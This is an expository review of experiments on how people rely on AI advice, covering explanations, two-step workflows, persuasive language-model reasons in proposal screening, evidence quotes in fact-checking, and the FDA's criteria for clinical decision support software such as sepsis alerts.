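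Even when participants disagreed with the AI, the explanations did little to help them tell good advice from bad. They switched to the AI's answer in 48 per cent of cases when it was right and 34 per cent when it was wrong, a much narrower gap than with the faces. Text and bar charts made people switch more often than the prediction alone did. But participants with no experience of AI who read the text switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73 per cent) as when it was right (77 per cent). In the face task people could look at the two photographs again, whereas no one can tell for certain from a student's record whether that student will drop out.

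### When answering first backfires

A second Bremen paper, *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), separates the effect of the workflow from that of the explanation. It compared four groups doing the same task as in the 2025 analysis, using either the one-step or the two-step workflow, with or without highlighted explanations. The 146 people in the two-step groups also appear to be the same as in the 2025 analysis, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

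The two-step workflow increased overreliance. The odds that a participant accepted a wrong prediction were about 1.6 times as high as in the one-step workflow, and explanations made no significant difference. The increase contradicts Buçinca and colleagues' results and the earlier finding that clinicians who diagnose first make better use of advice.

Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had worked on their own answer became more open to the AI's. Their 2025 data make this doubtful, because participants who took longer over a first answer were less likely to change it. The result also comes from an imaginary job with nothing at stake, and from only four wrong predictions, which were the same for everyone, so it might have been different with predictions about four other students.

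But the tasks also differed in a way that could explain the contradiction. Participants who had studied a picture of a meal could see when the AI's list left out an ingredient, and the clinicians had a rationale to check. The participants judging students got a prediction and perhaps three highlighted facts, which always supported the prediction. Answering first may help only when people can check something in the advice against what they have just seen.

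In the same paper, participants' scores on a trust questionnaire correlated only weakly with how often they agreed with the AI (*r* = 0.25), so stated trust accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in agreement. Explanations raised stated trust in the two-step workflow and slightly lowered it in the one-step workflow, but did not significantly change overreliance in either.

### Choosing the help case by case

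If forcing takes time and helps only sometimes, a system could reserve it for the people and cases that need it. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) explored how this *adaptive assistance* might work. Participants played doctors treating sick aliens and used a set of rules to find the best medicine for each alien's symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, an adequate one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent. Its explanation named an intermediate symptom that led to the medicine, and participants could check this explanation against the rules.

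In an experiment with 316 people, some worked with a timer that recommended 60 seconds per alien. Without the timer, it made little difference whether people saw the advice at once or answered first. With the timer, they took 41 seconds per alien when they saw the advice at once and 55 seconds when they answered first. Accuracy was similar, at 74 and 76 per cent, but people who saw the advice at once followed it in 59 per cent of the cases where it was wrong or merely adequate, compared with 44 per cent for those who answered first.

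Participants who overrelied most in the first ten minutes also tended to do so in the next ten. On hard puzzles under time pressure, these participants were right 55 per cent of the time when they got advice at once and 70 per cent when they answered before seeing it. The other participants were about as accurate either way and faster with advice at once. Swaroop and colleagues looked for these differences after the experiment and did not test a system that adapts to them.

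Such a system might work as follows:

1. Use the reviewer's earlier decisions to estimate how often she accepts wrong advice.
2. Estimate how hard the new case is, for example from the AI's uncertainty.
3. Look up how accurate and how fast similar people were on similar cases with each form of help.
4. Choose the form with the best balance of accuracy and time.

The last step needs a rule. A simple one, offered here as an illustration rather than as the researchers' own method, gives each form of help *f* a score:

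$$\text{score}(f) = A(f) - w \cdot T(f)$$

*A* is the expected accuracy in per cent and *T* the expected time in seconds. The weight *w* is the number of percentage points of accuracy that we would give up to save one second. Here is an invented example of a hard case and a reviewer who tends to overrely:

| Form of help | Accuracy | Time | Score at *w* = 0.2 | Score at *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
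| Advice at once | 55% | 40 s | 47 | 15 |
| Own answer first | 70% | 65 s | 57 | 5 |

Answering first raises the reviewer's accuracy by 15 points but takes 25 seconds longer, so it is better when *w*, the value of a second in accuracy points, is below 0.6. She should therefore answer first in a quiet clinic, where *w* might be 0.2, but see the advice at once in an emergency room with a queue of patients, where *w* might be 1. A colleague who is equally accurate either way but faster with advice at once should see it at once, whatever the value of *w*.

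Before the rule can be used, somebody has to set the weight and collect data on accuracy and time for every combination of person, case and form of help. Recognising an overrelier requires past cases in which the AI was wrong and the right answer later became known. In the alien experiment, personality questionnaires did not reliably identify overreliers.

Those measurements also have to come from people who get a mixture of forms. Without time pressure, participants who got the advice at once on only some puzzles overrelied on it more than participants who always got it that way. An adaptive system would also mix forms, so data from people who always saw the same form could underestimate overreliance on advice given at once.

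The method fails worst when the AI is wrong but confident. Suppose the AI is confident about 100 cases and wrong about five of them. The system classes all 100 as easy. In its records, people do well on easy cases when they see the advice at once, because the advice is nearly always right, so the system shows it at once for all 100. An overrelier then accepts most of the five errors, even though answering first would have helped her most on those cases. Swaroop and colleagues propose the AI's uncertainty as one way to estimate difficulty, and any system that relies on it alone will have this problem. Making the reviewer answer first on a random sample of the confident cases would partly help. It would catch only some of the errors in the sample and none outside it, but the hospital could estimate how often the AI is confidently wrong.

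## Screening innovation proposals: recommendations with and without written reasons

Whether a proposal for a health project deserves a closer look is more debatable than whether two photographs show the same man, which has a definite answer. A language model can write a plausible paragraph for or against a closer look. MIT Solve, a platform that runs yearly competitions for social ventures, let researchers test such written reasons on real proposals.

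*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which used 48 proposals from the platform's 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge. The evaluators, 72 experts and 156 community screeners, used a standard rubric to decide whether each proposal was good enough for the next stage. GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each proposal and named the criteria behind any failure. Each evaluator worked under two of three conditions, chosen at random: no AI, a bare recommendation, or a recommendation with written reasons.

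A second paper by the same team, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports 3,002 decisions, about 13 per evaluator and 63 per proposal. Evaluators were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal with either form of AI advice than without it.

### More agreement, no better decisions

Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a company blog post about the 2026 version of the study, puts agreement with GPT-4 at 54 per cent without AI advice and roughly 75 per cent with either form of it. Unaided evaluators therefore agreed with GPT-4 only slightly more often than the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin. If the advice never turned an evaluator against GPT-4's recommendation, it reversed about 21 of every 46 decisions that would otherwise have differed from that recommendation. The second paper gives the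 increase as 19 per cent, which fits these figures only if the 19 is in percentage points.

To check whether these changes were improvements, the researchers compared the evaluators' decisions with those of four independent experts. A *false pass* is a proposal that an evaluator advanced and the experts would have rejected. A *false rejection* is the reverse.

In the second paper, Lane and colleagues report that both kinds of advice led to better decisions than no advice, and that the reasons added nothing to the bare recommendation. An abstract for a November 2026 talk at TECHNIS, a research group on innovation and intellectual property, reports an improvement only from the bare recommendations. The researchers may have changed the benchmark or the analysis between versions. The difference may also be smaller than it sounds, because a modest gain can lose statistical significance without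 shrinking much. In both versions, the reasons made people follow GPT-4 more often without improving their decisions.

The extra compliance was mostly with recommendations to reject. According to Okoone, this reduced false passes, while the TECHNIS abstract calls the rise in false rejections substantial. Neither source gives the rates. Agreement was "roughly 75 per cent" in both conditions, so the two could still differ by a few points.

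At this stage of a competition, a false rejection is usually the worse mistake, because later judges can still stop a weak proposal but nobody reconsiders a rejected one. An organisation with many more good proposals than prizes might not mind losing one if similar ones remain. Venture capital firms, for example, consider 101 opportunities for each deal they close, according to a finding cited by Lane and colleagues. But the second paper has some evidence that the written reasons led to more rejections of unconventional proposals with high potential, which would be harder to replace.

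### An argument the evaluator did not have to make

Suppose GPT-4 recommends rejecting a proposal for a solar-powered vaccine refrigerator. An evaluator who sees only the word "fail" has to find the fault herself, and if she finds none, she may pass the proposal. If she also sees written reasons, she reads that the project lacks a convincing route to scale. She now has an argument for rejection, and it is hard to refute because it applies to most early projects.

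Lane and colleagues think that reviewers accept fluent reasons instead of checking the AI's recommendation themselves. They say this suppresses "productive overrides", in which a person correctly overrules the AI. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes them on an "illusion of explanatory depth", the feeling of understanding a decision after reading a convincing rationale. They also point out that GPT-4 produces both its verdict and its reasons by predicting likely text, so the reasons are not evidence of how it reached the verdict.

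Okoone reports that the researchers attribute the stronger effect on rejections to negativity bias, people's tendency to give negative information more weight. The instructions to GPT-4 may also have contributed. They required the model to name the criteria that a proposal failed, so a recommendation to reject came with a specific criticism, while a recommendation to pass came with nothing equivalent.

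If written reasons replace scrutiny, they should have the most influence where scrutiny is difficult. This can be tested because the rubric had both objective criteria, which facts could settle, and subjective criteria, which depended on personal judgement. When GPT-4 failed a proposal on objective criteria, evaluators followed its recommendation about as often with reasons as without. When it failed a proposal on subjective criteria, they followed its recommendation 12 percentage points more often with reasons.

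That fits an earlier experiment on reading comprehension, which Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes. Checking the AI's explanation was as hard as doing the task, and people simply accepted the AI's answer. If GPT-4 writes that the refrigerator has no working prototype, the evaluator can look in the application. Nothing in the application can tell her whether the idea is original enough. (Claims that people can look up elsewhere, as in fact-checking, are a separate case.)

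Mouse-tracking data also support this. When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on objective criteria, evaluators who clicked more were more likely to overrule it, especially if they had seen its reasons. Having reasons they could check may have helped them decide where to look. But Lane and colleagues note that these evaluators may already have been sceptical and clicked to find support for their own view.

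Following the reasons wasn't necessarily a mistake, since a good argument about a subjective criterion ought to change people's minds. But the evaluators who read the reasons ended up no closer to the four experts than those who saw only the recommendations, which suggests that the reasons didn't mostly point out real weaknesses.

A small eye-tracking study, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), gives more direct evidence of lost scrutiny. Explanations drew people's attention away from the shift plan they were supposed to be judging. Yet the explanations did not significantly change how much advice people accepted or how confident they were, and three participants missed them entirely. Looking less at the plan therefore doesn't always lead people to accept more advice, at least when the explanation is easy to overlook.

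At MIT Solve, the reasons influenced both experts and non-experts. However, the researchers counted people as experts if they worked for MIT Solve, sponsored it or reviewed for it. Someone with expertise in a proposal's subject, such as a vaccine storage specialist assessing a refrigerator, might still have resisted a weak argument.

### The same prediction in three tones

The MIT Solve experiment can't separate the effect of the reasons' content from the effect of their persuasiveness. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) varied persuasiveness on its own. Its 320 participants predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, another language model. One group saw only this prediction, and the other three also saw an explanation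 in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

The researchers kept only cases where GPT-4o made the same prediction under all three instructions, so a more forceful explanation was no more likely to be right. In the persuasive condition, they told the model to decide first and then argue for its decision. Participants saw the explanation appear word by word, which made it harder to skip, and learned the right answer after every case.

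Accuracy was about the same in all four groups, although the researchers had expected it to fall as the explanations became more persuasive. The explanations made people follow the AI more, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive versions also slowed people down and made them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones, but this needs a separate test.

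Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tried to give people more useful information than a persuasive explanation. In the experiment, 240 participants judged used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications into one piece of advice. Some also saw what the AI had concluded from each source separately. Independently of that, some saw explanations in ordinary language.

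Seeing the two sources conflict did not change people's decisions, although the researchers had hoped it would warn them about doubtful advice. Seeing the sources agree made people follow the advice more. Agreement did not make the advice more reliable in this study, because the researchers had chosen cars on which the AI was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not its sources agreed. This was slightly unfair to the participants, since agreement between two sources is usually good evidence. It is weaker evidence when one language model writes all the assessments, as GPT-4 did at MIT Solve. Evaluators there were also more inclined to follow GPT-4 if its reasons were consistent across criteria.

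The explanations in the car experiment did raise accuracy and appropriate reliance, although people got no better at rejecting wrong advice. The two findings are compatible. When a decision has only two possible answers, the gain in accuracy from an explanation is

$$\text{gain} = c \times (2a - 1)$$

where *c* is the share of decisions that the explanation switches to the AI's answer, and *a* is the share of those switched decisions on which the AI is right. Suppose an explanation switches 10 per cent of decisions. If the AI is right on 75 per cent of them, accuracy rises by 5 points. If it is right on half, accuracy stays the same, and if it is right on 40 per cent, accuracy falls by 2 points.

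People who follow a fairly good AI more often will do better even if they can't tell its good advice from its bad. An instruction to trust the AI more could have the same effect. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, GPT-4o was right roughly 70 per cent of the time. An explanation that switched a random 5 per cent of decisions to GPT-4o's answer would have raised accuracy by only 2 points, which is easy to miss. At MIT Solve, the reasons mainly affected rejections and subjective criteria. If GPT-4 agreed with the experts on only about half of the decisions that the reasons changed, we would expect more compliance and no improvement, which is what the researchers found.

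Both language models are now old. A newer one might be right more often, which would make following its recommendations less harmful, but its reasons might also be more persuasive when it is wrong.

### Correct according to whom?

At MIT Solve, a decision counts as an error if it disagrees with that of four experts, but another four might have decided differently. A panel of four can also split evenly, so the result depends partly on the rule for ties. Even the same experts may change their minds. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, challenge the assumption that scientists' ratings of early ideas are a fixed standard for measuring AI.

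Waiting to see which projects succeed would not solve the problem. Lane and colleagues note that the quality of a creative idea can be hard to measure even after someone has carried it out. A rejected project may also fail for lack of the prize money, in which case its failure doesn't show whether the rejection was right.

If the experts' mistakes are random, they make real effects look smaller. If the panel gets 20 per cent of proposals wrong by some better standard, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the evaluators, a true improvement of 10 points in the evaluators' accuracy would show up as only 6. Preferences that the experts share with GPT-4 are a more serious problem. If both favour familiar ideas, an evaluator who follows GPT-4 and rejects an unusual project is marked correct. Recommendations without written reasons would then look better than they are, and the count of false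 rejections would be too low.

Another limitation is that all 3,002 decisions concern the same 48 proposals. If GPT-4 disagreed with the experts on a quarter of them (an invented figure), the evidence on overruling wrong advice would come from 12 proposals, and replacing one expert could change which proposals are included.

MIT Solve can still reasonably want what the benchmark measures. Applicants deserve a decision that doesn't depend on which screener reads their proposal, and recommendations without written reasons seem to bring screeners closer to what the organisation's experts would decide. This doesn't establish whether the best projects are more likely to win.

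### A verdict, criteria or questions

According to Okoone, the researchers suggest giving evaluators reasons both for and against a proposal, stating when the AI is uncertain, and inviting disagreement. The first idea resembles Miller's evaluative AI, which did well in the experiment on house prices. But estimates of house prices can be checked against actual prices, and evaluators who get two equally fluent arguments about originality may just pick the one they already preferred. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate conclusions within an AI's assessment only when they conflict, and telling people what the conflict implies about reliability.

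AI could also help evaluators apply their own criteria. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, describes a tool from Cornell University that asks people to rank their criteria and then choose between pairs of options. The tool then shows where their choices depart from the ranking. Someone who ranks price first but keeps choosing red cars can change the ranking or add colour to the list. In one pilot, four teaching assistants used the tool on ten student projects. Their results were close to one another and to the final grades, though a pilot with four people is weak evidence. The method also requires criteria that people can put into words, so it may miss some of what makes a proposal promising.

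People can also follow criteria without understanding them. In *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids* (2022), people made better decisions after reading strategies that an AI had worked out. The researchers could not be sure that readers had understood the strategies, although they doubted that people had simply obeyed, since one experiment presented the strategy as advice. A computer could find the best strategy for those tasks, but a health competition has no such strategy, so a bad checklist could mislead every evaluator in the same way.

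Asking the evaluator questions might be safer than giving her written reasons, because questions don't supply the answer. To answer "Where does the application show that the refrigerator works without mains electricity?", she has to go back to the proposal, whereas a paragraph about its weaknesses gives her a reason to stop reading. This is a guess, because the MIT Solve experiment had no condition with questions. Dropping the verdict would also lose the improvement that came from recommendations without reasons. A two-step workflow could keep both benefits if the evaluator answered the questions and decided before she saw GPT-4's verdict.

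## Checking factual claims: evidence compared with explanations

Suppose a reviewer must decide whether to publish a verdict on the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. An AI system could give her its verdict, a confidence figure, written reasons or passages from its sources. Written reasons swayed even the experts at MIT Solve, but a reviewer of factual claims can look up the answer.

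### Two documents and a windmill

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people recruited online the windmill claim and seven others, all from professional fact-checking websites. For each claim, a mid-sized language model had read two documents and produced a verdict and a certainty figure. It judged the windmill claim false, with only 31 per cent certainty. Its verdicts were wrong for half of the claims. Participants could open the documents on the same screen and had five minutes to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

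One group also read an explanation of the verdict. In the windmill example, the explanation was that the claim came from a misrepresented quotation, and that a windmill on a good site can generate as much energy as was used to build it within three years. Another group read an explanation of the certainty figure, which listed the passages that had raised or lowered it. The remaining participants got only a sentence restating the verdict and the figure.

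The explanation of the 31 per cent contained a mistake that a careful reader could spot. According to the explanation, the words "will 'never generate' the energy invested" supported the claim and had made the AI less certain. Those words come from a headline saying that a professor did *not* say this. A participant who noticed the mistake could worry less about the low figure.

| | Certainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
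|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| Opened all the documents | 55% | 57% | 83% |

The explanations did not significantly change how often people used the AI's verdict, whether it was right or wrong. If we count "do more research" as the correct response to a wrong verdict, each group chose correctly 68 to 70 per cent of the time. People who saw explanations read somewhat less, apparently without being more gullible.

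Warren and colleagues conclude that written explanations need not cause overreliance when people have the evidence at hand. That may be right, but each participant saw only four wrong verdicts, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a few points. Every group also had the documents, so we can't tell how people would have done without them.

In a pilot version of the study, the researchers asked people whether each claim was true or false and set no time limit. People concentrated on the documents and paid little attention to the AI, so the researchers changed the question and added a time limit. The pilot suggests that people with two relevant documents and enough time may not need the AI's verdict.

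### What made raters accept wrong verdicts

AI companies pay people to rate their models' answers, and use the ratings to train and test the models. As the answers get harder to judge, the raters may need help from AI. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to it.

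Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested which kinds of help have this effect. Raters judged whether single sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, were accurate. An AI fact-checker judged the same sentences as follows:

1. It split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searched the web for evidence on each claim.
3. It copied out the most useful quotes.
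4. It reasoned about each claim from the quotes.
5. It gave a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence.

The researchers ran this 50 times per sentence. They took the most common verdict as final and used the share of valid runs that agreed with it as the confidence figure.

On 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7 per cent of the time and individual raters 75.1 per cent. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 per cent or lower, the AI was right only 60.5 per cent of the time. A majority vote of raters was right on 71.3 per cent of these. Jain and colleagues therefore let the AI decide the other sentences and looked for the best way to help people with these 280. They tested nine forms of help, each with about 72 raters, and compared them with a group without help. All raters could do their own research online.

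| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotes | Better | No clear change |
| Quotes and reasoning, no verdict | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict alone | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdict | Better | Worse |
| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

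Wrong AI verdicts reduced raters' accuracy most when they came with reasoning or a confidence figure. When the AI was right, raters who saw the quotes, reasoning and verdict together judged 84 to 86 per cent of sentences correctly, compared with 71 per cent for unaided raters. When the AI was wrong, they were significantly less accurate than unaided raters, and overall they were not significantly more accurate.

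Search results and quotes were the only form of help that raised overall accuracy. Raters with quotes were correct 79.3 per cent of the time when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they were correct 64.0 per cent of the time, slightly more often than unaided raters (61.5 per cent). The AI may sometimes have found the right page but misread it, and a rater who reads the quote can still get the right answer.

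The result for opposing arguments is surprising because another experiment found the reverse. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied people who could not verify the AI's answer. Showing them the model's reasoning, or an explanation written afterwards, made them accept more answers, both right and wrong. Only arguments for and against the answer helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. DeepMind's raters could search the web, so they needed a counterargument less. Opposing arguments also gave them twice as much text to read as any other form of help, and many may have skipped it.

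By a later round, raters had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on all sentences had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent. Quotes no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and raters did worse when shown the full display, including verdict and confidence, than with no help.

Before that round, Jain and colleagues had combined the AI's confident verdicts with the majority votes of raters who saw quotes. This raised accuracy on the 1,918 sentences to 91.3 per cent, though some of those raters had practised in earlier experiments, and the researchers had chosen the 62 per cent cut-off using the same sentences. Most of the remaining errors were on sentences where the AI was confident, which did not go to raters. The published percentages imply that the AI alone made about 236 errors, with about 125 on those sentences and about 111 among the 280 that went to people.

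### Can the reader check the answer?

Fok and Weld (2023) suggest a general reason why quotes might work better than reasoning. Their paper *In Search of Verifiability* argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Most explanations instead describe how the AI reached its answer.

The same kind of explanation can pass this test on one task and fail it on another. Suppose an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia that says so. The reader can confirm the claim from that sentence alone. Now suppose the AI calls a film review positive and highlights the praise for the special effects. The reader still has to read the rest of the review, because the reviewer might go on to call the film terrible.

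Fok and Weld listed 29 earlier tests of explanations and asked whether the person and the AI together had done better than either alone. They had in all five tests where the explanation allowed people to verify the AI's answer, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, people had done just as well with only the AI's answer and confidence score. The sharp split may partly reflect how Fok and Weld classified the explanations, since they decided themselves which ones allowed verification and the results were already public.

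A claim can also be easy to verify if it is true but hard to refute if it is false. If an AI says that a maze has a way out and draws the path, anyone can check it. But if the path crosses a wall, the maze may still have another way out. Similarly, a passage about energy payback shows that one source contradicts the windmill claim, but not that no better source supports it.

On this view, faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision, because a passage about windmills is equally useful whether or not it influenced the AI's verdict. Sun's (2026) thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, includes the windmill study but treats faithfulness as essential, because an unfaithful explanation can hide how a model fails. I think each view is right for a different user. Someone checking one claim needs a passage she can verify, while someone deciding whether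 to use the system for the next thousand claims needs to know what its verdicts depend on.

Fok and Weld also object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance. If a person is right 60 per cent of the time and an AI 99.999 per cent, it is sensible for the person to follow the AI, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. They would judge reliance by whether the person went with whichever of the two was more likely to be right. By that standard, DeepMind's raters had good reason not to defer on the 280 difficult sentences, where they were better than the AI.

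### When checking is worth the effort

A reviewer who could check an answer may still not bother. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat this as a choice. On their account, people weigh what they would gain by checking against the effort, and simply follow the AI when checking isn't worth it. In a simplified form, a person checks when

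$$p \times b > c$$

where *p* is the chance that checking will turn a wrong answer into a right one, *b* is what a right answer is worth to her, and *c* is the cost of checking. Suppose the AI is wrong in one case out of five, and a check always reveals the right answer. If a right answer earns 50 cents, a check is worth 10 cents on average. If it earns one cent, a check is worth a fifth of a cent, and hardly anyone would make the effort.

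Five experiments with 731 people tested the account. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path to that exit highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In the largest mazes, with 50 squares to a side, people accepted fewer wrong exits when they saw the highlighted path. In the smallest, with 10 squares to a side, the path made no difference. The account predicts this, because a maze that small is about as easy to solve as to check. The researchers had also expected a benefit in mazes with 25 squares to a side, but found none.

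Making the path harder to follow removed the benefit. Participants who got the path as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right", accepted wrong exits about as often as people with no explanation. Paying 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze reduced overreliance. In the last experiment, people put a higher dollar value on explanations that were easier to follow and on explanations for harder mazes.

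In one version, the path turned blue where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong exit. But a system that could mark where its own path broke the rules would already have detected its own error. Even with the ordinary highlights, every error left a visible trace, which is true of few real explanations. Written reasons for a claim about windmills, for example, can be wrong without any visible sign.

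The account may still help explain why people read so much in the windmill study, where 64 per cent of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that linked to outside pages, only 10 to 28 per cent of people clicked. Warren and colleagues think people read more in the windmill study partly because the documents were on the same screen, so checking took less effort.

### Thirteen errors or thirty

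In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared written reasons with other kinds of help on puzzles rather than factual claims. In one experiment, 100 students in five groups of 20 chose which of eight pictures completed a grid of shapes. One group worked without AI. The other four saw an AI's answer, either alone or with one addition: written reasons, a heat map, or the probability the AI gave each option. The AI was wrong on four of the ten puzzles.

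When the AI was wrong, people given written reasons found the right answer 16.2 per cent of the time, compared with 37.5 per cent for people given probabilities. The first version of the paper concluded that explanations substantially reduce people's ability to recover from the AI's errors. The revised version, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found no significant difference among the four kinds of help (*p* = .055).

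The original test looks unreliable. Its statistic for errors caught is identical to the one for overall accuracy, which suggests a copying mistake. The test also seems to have included an artificial group that the researchers created by reusing answers from the people who saw probabilities.

Twenty people with four wrong answers each have 80 chances to catch an error, so 16.2 per cent means 13 errors caught and 37.5 per cent means 30. If all four kinds of help were equally good, differences at least this large would turn up by chance about once in 18 experiments. Researchers usually require no more than once in 20. The result suggests that probabilities help more on these puzzles but doesn't establish it, especially since these percentages are the lowest and highest of four. The result also doesn't show that the four kinds of help are equally good, because groups of 20 can miss quite large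 differences. A larger experiment should test whether probabilities help more.

When the AI was wrong, people chose the right picture 16.2 per cent of the time. In the other 83.8 per cent of cases, some accepted the AI's answer, and others rejected it but chose a different wrong picture. People without AI solved only 24.6 per cent of the puzzles, so distrusting the AI's answer often wasn't enough to find the right one.

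In a separate experiment, 27 students answered similar puzzles before seeing the AI's answer, after seeing it, and again after an explanation. When the AI was wrong, they were right about 34 per cent of the time both before and after the explanation. The explanations, which were either written reasons or heat maps, made them more confident but no more accurate.

Written reasons worked much better on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Here too each group had 20 people, and the AI was right on 60 per cent of the questions.

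| Help with LSAT questions | AI errors caught | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and reasons written by the AI | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and reasons written by experts | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The difference in accuracy is large and statistically significant. We should be more careful with the result for errors caught, because the paper again gives the same statistic for both measures.

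An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of the AI's argument against the text. Comparing a paragraph with a grid of shapes is harder. The AI's probabilities were also less informative for the LSAT, where it often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. Cohen and colleagues caution that the experiments differed in model, task and explanation, so they can't say which difference mattered. If checking against the text is what helped, written reasons for a claim about a windmill would need the source documents next to them, because the claim alone doesn't contain the answer.

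### Accurate quotes that mislead

DeepMind warned its raters that the quotes were guaranteed to come from the web page but might still be untrustworthy, insufficient or irrelevant. The windmill claim shows why raters needed this warning. The original text said that a badly placed windmill may never generate as much energy as was used to build it, but that one on a good site could do so in three years or less. An internet meme left out the part about good sites. An AI that selected only the part about badly placed windmills would quote the text accurately but still support a false claim.

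Warren and colleagues warn that such cherry-picking could be highly persuasive. Their participants seemed fairly alert to it, but the documents were short. The researchers had also removed the sources' names so that people would not judge a passage by its publisher. Some participants then looked for other signs of quality and trusted passages with statistics, although they could not know where the numbers came from.

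Showing the source and the surrounding text would help with both problems but take longer to read. Raters with quotes already took about four minutes per sentence. With roughly six raters per sentence, each majority vote took about 25 minutes of work. That is practical for the 280 sentences on which the AI was unsure. Checking the other 1,638 at the same speed, to find the roughly 125 confident errors among them, would take about 700 hours.

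## Sepsis alerts and the US rule on independent review

A doctor who gets a sepsis alert in a crowded emergency department may have less time to check it than the raters had for a single sentence, and she has less evidence to check.

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It kills many patients, so doctors try to give antibiotics early. But the early signs, such as fever, a fast pulse and low blood pressure, also occur in patients with other conditions. A blood culture can identify the bacteria, but it often takes a day or more. Patients may die if doctors wait for the result, but treating every fever as sepsis gives many people unnecessary antibiotics.

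Hospitals use software that monitors patients' records and warns staff when sepsis looks likely. In the United States, whether such software counts as a medical device depends partly on whether clinicians can check its advice for themselves.

### The four criteria

In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed some software that advises health professionals from the legal definition of a medical device. That software escapes device regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document, explains the four criteria that the software has to meet:

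1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

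A program that reads X-rays fails Criterion 1, so it is a device however well it explains itself. For software that meets the first three criteria, the explanation decides the matter. To meet Criterion 4, the FDA recommends telling the professional:

- what the software is for, who should use it and for which patients
- which information it needs, how to obtain it and why it is relevant
- in plain language, how the developers built and tested it, including the data they used and the results of clinical studies
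- what it knows about this patient, and what is missing or unexpected in the record.

The first three items are mostly global explanation, and the last is local. A company can meet these requirements while using machine learning and keeping its code and parameters secret, as long as the professional can understand the inputs, the sources and the evidence that the method works.

Two of the FDA's examples show how much it expects a doctor to be able to check. One program ranks chemotherapy drugs by searching a database of clinical studies. It meets Criterion 4 because the doctor gets the full study reports, a summary of each study's strength, and a note of which studies best match her patient. Another program ranks depression treatments in much the same way. It fails the criterion because it does not supply the full reports or identify the closest matches. A doctor using the second program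 would know where the ranking came from but could not check whether the evidence applied to her patient.

### No time to review

A sepsis alarm fails Criterion 4 whatever information comes with it, because the FDA does not accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet that criterion. The FDA's reason is that the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. It adds that urgency increases automation bias, which can also lead people to do nothing because no alert appeared.

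If an alert fails the test, the FDA can regulate it as a device, which may include reviewing its safety and effectiveness before sale. In 2024, for example, the agency authorised the Sepsis ImmunoScore, which uses machine learning to estimate a patient's risk of sepsis. The rule therefore relies on clinicians to catch errors if they have time, and otherwise on the FDA.

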